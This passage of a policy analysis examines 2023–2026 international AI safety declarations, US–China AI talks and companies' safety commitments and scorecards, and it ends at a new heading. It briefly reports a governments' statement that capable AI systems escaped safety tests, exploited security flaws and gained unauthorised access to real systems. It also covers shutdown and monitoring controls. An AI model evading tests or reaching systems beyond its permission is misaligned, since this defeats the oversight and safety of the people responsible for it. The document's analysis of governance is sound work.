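In September 2026 a group of governments tried the other approach, making strong demands and accepting that some powers would stay away. Their "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" is the appeal to the United Nations that Linford reported when twenty countries backed it. *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers of 21 countries had signed, along with the European Commission, by the time the Dutch government published it on 22 September. They included the heads of government of Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore.

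The signatories gave recent events as their reason. Capable AI systems, they wrote, had escaped safety tests, exploited security flaws and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They went on to make demands of three groups:

- AI companies should adopt transparent safety measures. These include mandatory testing before a model's launch, and assessment by qualified outside experts with enough access to judge the risks.
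- Governments and regional bodies should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can obtain trusted evaluations.
- Members of the UN should build on existing mechanisms and consider a new international body. It would set standards, verify compliance, and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

"Mandatory" is stronger than any wording on testing in the four summit declarations. The demand for outside experts with sufficient access is also more exact than most such texts, which matters because an evaluator who can only send a model questions through its public website may miss a great deal. But the text uses "should" throughout, and the companies addressed in the first demand did not sign. Under the third demand, governments only have to "consider" a new body. Any of the 21 could have made testing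 mandatory at home without waiting for the others, although a small country that did so alone would risk losing access to new models.

The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign the Call, so the signatories were mostly asking for control over technology that other countries develop. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline. France and the UK had their own plans. President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris seven weeks after the Call. In the week of the Call, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the UK's coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

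### The Paris Call

Macron's meeting took place on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. The meeting produced a declaration signed by both companies and governments, which the Élysée published that evening in its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

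Published lists of the signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The latest official list, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine of each. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc's list leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but includes the Japanese company Sakana AI, which is not on the official list.

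The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. The European Commission had signed the Call for Control but is not on the official list for this text, which covers how to evaluate the models the Commission regulates under the AI Act. At least seven of the Network's ten members have now signed at least one of the two documents, but only Canada has clearly signed both.

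#### A common framework for evaluation

The first of the Paris Call's three commitments comes closest to a shared definition of good practice. Policymakers, researchers and developers are "committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to build on existing ones and use common technical standards, tools and methods that keep pace with the models. The Paris Call mentions cyber attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. It also suggests that the Network could make methods and results easier to compare.

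They also agreed to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository. This may be the most useful sentence in the declaration, because an outsider could check in a year whether the format and the repository exist, and with a standard format readers could quickly see where two testers had measured different things. However, each publisher decides for itself which findings are sensitive, which leaves a large gap.

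#### Responsibilities of developers and governments

The second commitment covers responsibility, and its wording is much stronger in some clauses than in others. Developers "commit to disclose" their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to having a way to shut down any model operations under their control, including during training and internal use. The reference to internal use extends this commitment to systems that companies have not released.

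The promise about outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside testing today could reasonably argue that it already complies. A firmer clause might have required each developer to give at least one independent evaluator access to every new frontier model before release, and to publish a summary of the findings within 30 days. Fewer companies would probably have signed it, but readers could have checked whether the signatories kept the promise.

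On open models, developers only "acknowledge" a risk. Anyone can download and alter a model whose weights are public, and a technique called abliteration removes the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Mistral AI, which publishes them, both signed, but they might not have if the verb had been stronger.

Governments recognise that their laws need to specify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, but they do not say who that should be.

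#### Warnings and incident reports

The last commitment is to share information and give early warning. Signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and in reporting serious cyber incidents, losses of control and earlier signs of danger. Governments commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels. Signatories also recognise the value of "exploring whether" a new mechanism for cooperation would help and what its scope could be. That wording usually means the delegations could not agree.

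None of the three commitments has a deadline, and no organisation has the job of reporting on progress. The common framework could therefore end up like the Seoul thresholds. The UK may provide some follow-up, as it wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 would bring back the United States and China, the two governments whose absence most weakens the Paris Call, and both would have to agree to any text.

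### The American position

The US government wants to lead in measuring AI, but it objects to international bodies that would tell it what to do with the results. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, directs federal agencies to develop the science of evaluating AI and to test frontier models for national security risks. It also criticises international organisations for promoting "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, and devotes a section to countering Chinese influence in those bodies. The mandate of the American testing centre reflects the same position.

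Bessent, who leads on both AI policy and economic relations with China, told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that the greatest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He added that China was willing to talk about AI only because the US was in front. In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

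Measurement suits a country in this position because common tests can help American companies sell abroad and show how far behind a rival is, without obliging the US to hold anything back. A shared risk limit is less attractive because the leading country's models would probably reach it first. The opposing argument is that the leader is best placed to pause, because it can lose some ground and still be ahead. The administration has not accepted that argument so far. When Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on an alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

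This makes the American absence from the Paris Call fairly easy to understand. The text is mild, but signing it would mean endorsing common standards that the US did not write. The Paris Call also approvingly cites the Call for Control, which proposes an international body to verify compliance.

### The Chinese position

China's government says it wants more international governance of AI, preferably through the United Nations. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports a risk-based system for testing and assessing AI. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. Both complaints are aimed largely at the United States, which restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, with headquarters in Shanghai.

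China's national committee on cybersecurity standards publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which separates risks in the technology itself from risks in its use and pairs them with technical and managerial countermeasures. The second version, from September 2025, pays more attention to loss of human control and to the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A Western tester would recognise most of these concerns. But the framework is guidance, and much of it is general, so a Chinese laboratory and a British one could not run the same test from it on its own.

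In December 2024 an industry alliance published AI safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. The companies promised to have specialist teams look for weaknesses by attacking their models before release, to protect their data and infrastructure, and to be more open about what they do. These commitments overlap considerably with those Western companies made in Seoul seven months earlier, though hardly any company signed both.

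China is not a member of the Network, which grew from the Seoul leaders' declaration, and China had no part in that declaration. It has a possible counterpart to the Network's institutes in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together several Chinese research bodies and began work in early 2025. Admitting the association would let testers in the two main AI powers compare methods directly. Members might resist on security grounds, since an evaluation of what a model can do in a cyber attack could also help attackers.

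China's absence from the Call for Control is harder to explain than its absence from the Network, because the Call was addressed to the UN, where China says AI governance belongs. China may be absent because the proposed body would verify compliance, which could mean outsiders inspecting Chinese laboratories, or because other governments had written the text. China has published no explanation that settles the question.

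### What the US and China agreed between themselves

While other governments were writing declarations, the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, negotiated separately. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to an official dialogue on AI. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two countries should develop and govern the technology together, according to 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. Fudan University (2026) judged that the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, American and Chinese affairs specialists were more guarded about what the new channels would achieve.

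On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under their mechanism for trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). American and Chinese officials had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but those talks led to no lasting channel.

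Xi's state visit to the US, which ended on 25 September, produced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The two governments announced the results in separate statements. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets them side by side, and they match almost phrase for phrase, except that the White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council of an "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement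 does not use it. The word "incident", which neither statement defines, could cause more trouble. If one government considers an AI agent breaking into a foreign company's network an incident and the other considers it ordinary crime, the alert may never be sent.

Testing was not among the published results in September, but it was on the agenda for the next round. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, ChinaTechNews reported. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also listed sharing testing methods among the dialogue's aims. Such an exchange could matter more than another declaration with fifty signatures, because the two countries have most of the developers whose models need testing. But it would not amount to a shared definition,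 since each side could read the other's methods and keep using its own.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Biden and Xi made a similar statement in 2024, but only about decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described is much broader, though "involved" could mean anything from making the decision to watching a machine make it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also described an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, and said that Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Because BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, a drafter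 should not rely on the phrase "minimum guardrails" until one of the governments publishes what it covers.

According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) noted that disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved. The dialogue on AI began inside the trade talks, so a quarrel over chips or tariffs could interrupt it for reasons unrelated to safety.

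### Whether a declaration without risk limits is worth signing

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) criticised the Paris Call as soon as it appeared. According to Stanciuc's report on the signing, CeSIA objected that the declaration sets no level of risk at which every signatory would have to stop and includes no means of enforcement.

CeSIA had been asking for such limits since at least September 2025, when it helped organise an appeal for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. More than 200 people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported. The Paris Call came less than two months before that deadline and set no red lines.

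The wording of the declaration supports the criticism. Signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but these are whatever standards the competent national authorities have established or recognised. Strict compliance therefore requires little where an authority has set a low standard, and nothing where it has set none. Two signatories could respond to the same alarming result in opposite ways and both keep their commitments. The US, China, Google and Meta, whose signatures mattered most, did not sign despite the mild wording.

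Defenders of declarations reply that later work can refer to them. Officials can cite an agreed text when they ask for staff or money, and the next drafters can start from it instead of reopening old arguments. The Seoul statement of intent is good evidence for this. It led to a Network that has survived a change of American government and still publishes guidance on testing. The Paris Call names that Network as a way to make results comparable.

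The Paris Call cites the Seoul company commitments, the Call for Control, the G7's work on AI and a meeting of the UN Security Council. It does not mention the Bletchley, New Delhi or February 2025 declarations, although the last of these came from the same French president. Diplomatic tact explains some of these choices, but the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control also ask named groups to do particular things, which the New Delhi and 2025 texts mostly do not. Drafters seem to cite earlier declarations that contain something specific.

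There is also a case for agreeing on measurement before limits, because countries that set a limit first might argue for years over whether a particular model had crossed it. On this view, the common framework should come first, and CeSIA is asking for limits before countries have agreed on how to measure against them.

The second step has never followed, which weakens that reply. Since 2023, declarations between governments have helped create a scientific report, a network of testers and several channels for talks, all useful. But they have produced no shared risk limit, and the one firm plan to work on thresholds disappeared between the Seoul and Paris summits. CeSIA is therefore right about what is missing, though the Paris Call was still worth signing for its promises on evaluation. Those promises are specific enough to check. If the signatories reach the 2027 G20 summit without a standard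 format for their findings or a public repository for them, the Paris Call will have failed at the part its defenders consider achievable.

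## Getting companies to make the same promises and keep them

Companies have to do most of the work that government declarations call for, so a shared definition also depends on what companies promise. Later pledges borrow heavily from eight commitments that seven American developers made to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

The companies promised to test their models for weaknesses by having people attack them, share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, research the harm AI may do to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

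Some of the commitments were quite specific. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), a company had to limit access to its weights to staff whose jobs required it and set up a programme for detecting insider threats. Others, such as a promise to "commit generally" to protecting children, were so general that nobody could say what would count as keeping them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the commitments had no deadline and that the White House created no way to monitor them.

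### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

On 21 May 2024 the UK government and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and included Zhipu from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined days before the Paris summit of February 2025, which brought the total to 20.

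The text is short enough to read in a few minutes, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces it. It repeats nearly all the White House promises under the name of "current best practices". The main addition is that each company had to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the Paris summit. Eight clauses set out what the company must do, and most of them leave it something important to decide:

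| Clause | What the company must do | What it may decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Whether to assess them before and during training, and which outside evaluations to consider |
| II | Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, monitor how close its models are, and explain the choice with examples | What "severe", "intolerable" and "adequately mitigated" mean, and which "trusted actors" to consult |
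| III | Describe how it will choose and apply safeguards | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | Set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and neither develop nor deploy the model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below it | Whether the remaining risk is below the threshold |
| V | Keep improving its ability to do all this, taking account of emerging best practice and international standards | How much to invest |
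| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" | How much is sufficient |
| VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out the clauses above, and share further detail with trusted actors such as its own government | What is too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders help to assess its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework | Whether outsiders take part at all |

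The promise to stop, in clause IV, is the strongest in the text, and the White House commitments contain nothing like it. But the company sets the limit, measures the risk and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. The drafters added that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but did not say who should be able to do so. The British menu of 2023 was stricter because it called for different observers to reach the same answer.

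"As appropriate" occurs four times in the eight clauses. Another gap is the definition of frontier AI, which covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose best model is slightly behind the leaders' could argue that its promises don't yet apply. The July 2023 version of the White House commitments had the same weakness because it covered only models more powerful than any already released. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best, so the commitments applied to every signatory.

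Companies may change their approach as the science develops, but they must publicly explain the change and their reasons. This is one of the more useful provisions in the text because it means that rewriting a policy breaks a company's promise only if the company doesn't explain the change.

### What the twelve policies have in common

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. Only four companies had published one when *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) appeared a year later. By late 2025, at least twelve had published one or announced plans to, more than half of them during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The Seoul deadline probably contributed to the increase.

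In the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR checks the twelve policies for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. All except Naver's cover the security of model weights.

Agreement is weaker on the elements that could delay a product. Nine policies contain capability thresholds, nine say when or how often the company will run evaluations, and nine set conditions for halting a release. Eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities during a test. Under the other five, a company could test a model with little effort, get a low score and still comply with its own policy.

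Clause IV of the Seoul text covers both developing and deploying a model. By METR's count, only six policies set conditions for halting both: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia have them only for development, and Cohere has none for either. METR did not design its categories to measure compliance with Seoul, so the match is approximate, but six of 20 signatories is a low figure for the central promise.

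The companies' policies also cover different risks. Eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyber attacks. Six companies track whether a model could automate AI research. Google DeepMind and Nvidia include manipulation, and Cohere and Nvidia include unlawful discrimination. Cohere leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the studies behind those fears "limited in their methodological maturity". Most of the others don't explain what they leave out, which makes their choices harder to challenge than Cohere's.

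The policies also use the word "critical" differently. OpenAI uses it for the higher of two levels, meaning that a model could create a new kind of threat, while Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels".

### Companies that published nothing and companies that rewrote

Six signatories had published no framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. The list comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI. Two other signatories, IBM and Samsung, are neither on this list nor among the twelve companies with frameworks.

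None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework so far, and Mistral, the only signatory from the European Union, did not publish one either. Chinese participation had been one of the main attractions of the Seoul commitments, since China's government had not signed the ministers' statement at the same summit. Mistral faced no visible consequences for not publishing, and was among the companies that signed the Paris Call in November 2026.

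Among companies that did publish, xAI is the clearest case of retreat. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that these results led xAI to drop the thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's test results, despite a promise in its framework to share them.

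OpenAI's April 2025 revision lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model that adds nothing to what rivals already offer might not reach them. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors in this way could let the whole industry lower its standards. The companies answer that holding back one model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. That may well be true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, their standards will fall to those of the least careful company.

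Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and narrows the earlier promise to hold back a model whenever safeguards were not ready. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on. The company gave its reasons, as the Seoul text requires of anyone who changes course. But the new policy is harder to reconcile with the promise to stop, which makes no exception for what competitors do.

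A company may have good reason to change a commitment, such as discovering that a threshold measures the wrong thing or that a safeguard it thought necessary is useless. Stelling and colleagues found several commitments that had become weaker or vaguer. They complain that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or backing away from a promise.

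### How to judge whether a company kept a promise

Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, according to Holyrood's *Global tech companies agree on historic AI safety commitments*. To do that fairly, someone has to turn the text into a test that would give the same answer whoever applied it. The procedure is roughly this:

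1. Divide each clause into single actions and write a yes-or-no question for each, before looking at any company.
2. Choose a cut-off date and decide which documents count as evidence.
3. For every answer, record the passage that supports it.
4. Have two people score every company separately and measure how often they agree.
5. Settle the disagreements, then publish the questions, the evidence and the scores.

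Clause II, on thresholds, would produce at least four questions. Has the company published a threshold for each severe risk it tracks? Has it explained how it chose those thresholds? Has it described a situation in which its model would pose an intolerable risk? Could two outsiders with the same test results agree on whether the model had crossed a threshold? A careful reader can answer the first three from the policy alone. Answering the fourth requires a trial in which two people judge real results without having discussed them.

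Some clauses are hard to treat this way. A company that never assesses risks during training can say that doing so was not appropriate. A scorer could instead check whether the company said when it would assess its models and then did so at those times, but that is a stricter promise than the one it signed. Clause VIII requires a company to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", so a company can fully comply by saying that they do not.

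Disagreements between scorers are useful evidence. When two careful people read the same documents and reach different answers, it is often because the promise is worded unclearly, and the company may have been just as unsure what it meant.

### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues followed most of this procedure for the 2023 White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the original text, and applied them to all 16 signatories, making 480 decisions in total. They accepted as evidence only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every item, each supplying a source and a quotation, and the whole team discussed the items on which the two disagreed.

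The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues describe as substantial. That is a little generous. Since just over half of the final answers were "yes", two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the result by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

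κ = (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

By this rough estimate, the scorers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The researchers blame much of the initial disagreement on the ambiguity of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents. Later drafters should take that seriously, because the scorers were trained and had a written rubric, and members of the public would have neither.

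Results varied greatly between commitments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Eight companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. This is surprising because a reward scheme works best if people know about it.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it describes.

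### How the safety frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues compared the twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wrote 65 criteria covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving firm commitments higher scores than phrases like "we may consider".

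The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The table lists these results alongside METR's count of elements and the White House scores.

| Company | Elements in its policy, out of nine (METR) | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | White House score (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 83% |
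| G42 | 9 | 24% | Did not sign |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 67% |
| Google | 9 | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | 50% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | Did not sign |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | Did not sign |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 43% |

The percentages in the last two columns are based on different criteria, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it kept a third of its promises. The comparison between the first two columns of figures is more informative. Six companies have all nine of METR's elements, yet their frameworks score between 18% and 34%, so a policy can cover everything it should and still commit the company to very little.

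No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover unforeseen kinds of risk. All scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would tolerate. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and most had no dedicated executive in charge of risk, although Anthropic described such a role in detail.

Stelling and colleagues also added up the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that matched the best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On governance alone it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Anyone drafting a shared definition can therefore find much of a stronger common policy in the twelve published documents, and at least one company has already accepted each part of it.

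The scoring process was less rigorous than in the White House study. One researcher first assessed each criterion and two others then reviewed the scores, so there is no rate of agreement between independent scorers. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that finished third, well ahead of several much larger developers. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check G42's.

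The best-known scorecard, the AI Safety Index, comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. It covers much more than written policies. The July 2025 edition used 33 indicators in six areas, and a panel of outside experts assigned letter grades based on the evidence. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top overall grade among eight companies, a C+, and Alibaba came last with a D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than today's.

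These scorecards sometimes rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes its threat scenarios more explicitly, while Google's often uses phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The AI Safety Index and another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, both rank Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch gave it 20% and Meta 5%. These two scorecards count policies but also other evidence, such as safety research and model cards. A company can truthfully quote whichever ranking flatters it, so readers need to know what each one measures.

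### Where public evidence runs out

A zero in the White House study can mean that a company broke its promise or that it published nothing. The difference matters a great deal for the security of model weights, because a company that described its defences in full would be helping thieves. Some firms may also have given a government information that they cannot disclose. A better scale would distinguish between kept, broken and unknown. The averages would be less striking, but the scale would show where an auditor with access to the company should look first.

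Scores can also be too generous. Labelling AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no such material received the points automatically. Among the eight that do make it, the average was 84%. Every company received a point for joining an information-sharing forum, whether or not it shared anything there, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US institute. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of some abuse.

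A company's own documents are especially poor evidence of what it does when a promise becomes inconvenient. At Bletchley in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks so that each company would control the evidence about itself. That is fair to the companies, but a scorer who follows this rule will miss this kind of failure.

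The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the first seven may already have been doing most of what they promised. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done to fulfil it and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise.

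Companies have only partly answered their critics. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories of the White House commitments what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. Their answers gave good evidence of red teaming and watermarking, but much less of information sharing or public reporting. The Future of Life Institute also sends companies a questionnaire where they can supply unpublished evidence.

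Companies that signed the White House commitments have one strong defence: seven of the eight commitments did not require them to publish anything, so they could have met those seven without disclosing it. Companies that signed at Seoul lack this defence because clause VII makes openness a separate duty, with exceptions for danger and commercial secrets. A company's silence is therefore much better evidence of failure under the Seoul text than under the White House commitments.

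Growing legal risk may now make companies less willing to make precise commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. The possibility of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will". Scorers who reward firm wording encourage companies to be precise, but they can offer only a better reputation.

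### Whether the later pledges are easier to check

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, developers made two further promises, known as the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. They promised to contribute anonymised statistics on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills, and to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures. The first promise is easier for outsiders to check, because they can see whether a company has released the statistics. The second has no starting point or date, so a company might meet it by adding a single test in Hindi. Neither promise concerns severe risks, so the New Delhi commitments add to the Seoul text without replacing any of it.

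The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are much harder to check. They came from a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles held in Scotland in September and the confidential discussions that followed. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the ten principles as values. For example, according to *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (ABC News, 2026), AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and humans must always control it because the "stakes are ultimate".

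It is unclear who has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the announcement by the charity that ran the discussions, the Ditchley Foundation, refers only to contributors and participants. It says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to offer values against which people can judge their choices. That is a reasonable purpose, and the principles may influence how executives talk about their work. But they contain no date and no specific duty, so a scorer could not turn them into yes-or-no questions.

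The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a better candidate. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking into systems or gaining access to them in unintended ways.
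- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and that three of them were already discussing an industry standards body.

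At first the accord had no deadlines, and President Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In early December the companies and the administration agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but reports no known penalty for missing them.

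These are the easiest company promises to check since 2023, because on 1 January anyone can ask six companies whether they have hired an auditor, and the answer will be yes or no. The accord also provides for independent oversight, which Stelling and colleagues found mostly missing from the safety frameworks.

It is less demanding than the Seoul commitments in other ways. The four layers include no thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model, and each company writes its own minimum standards. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is also no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could meet its deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, even if it provided no data until the summer and published none of the findings.

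## Agreeing on how to run an evaluation

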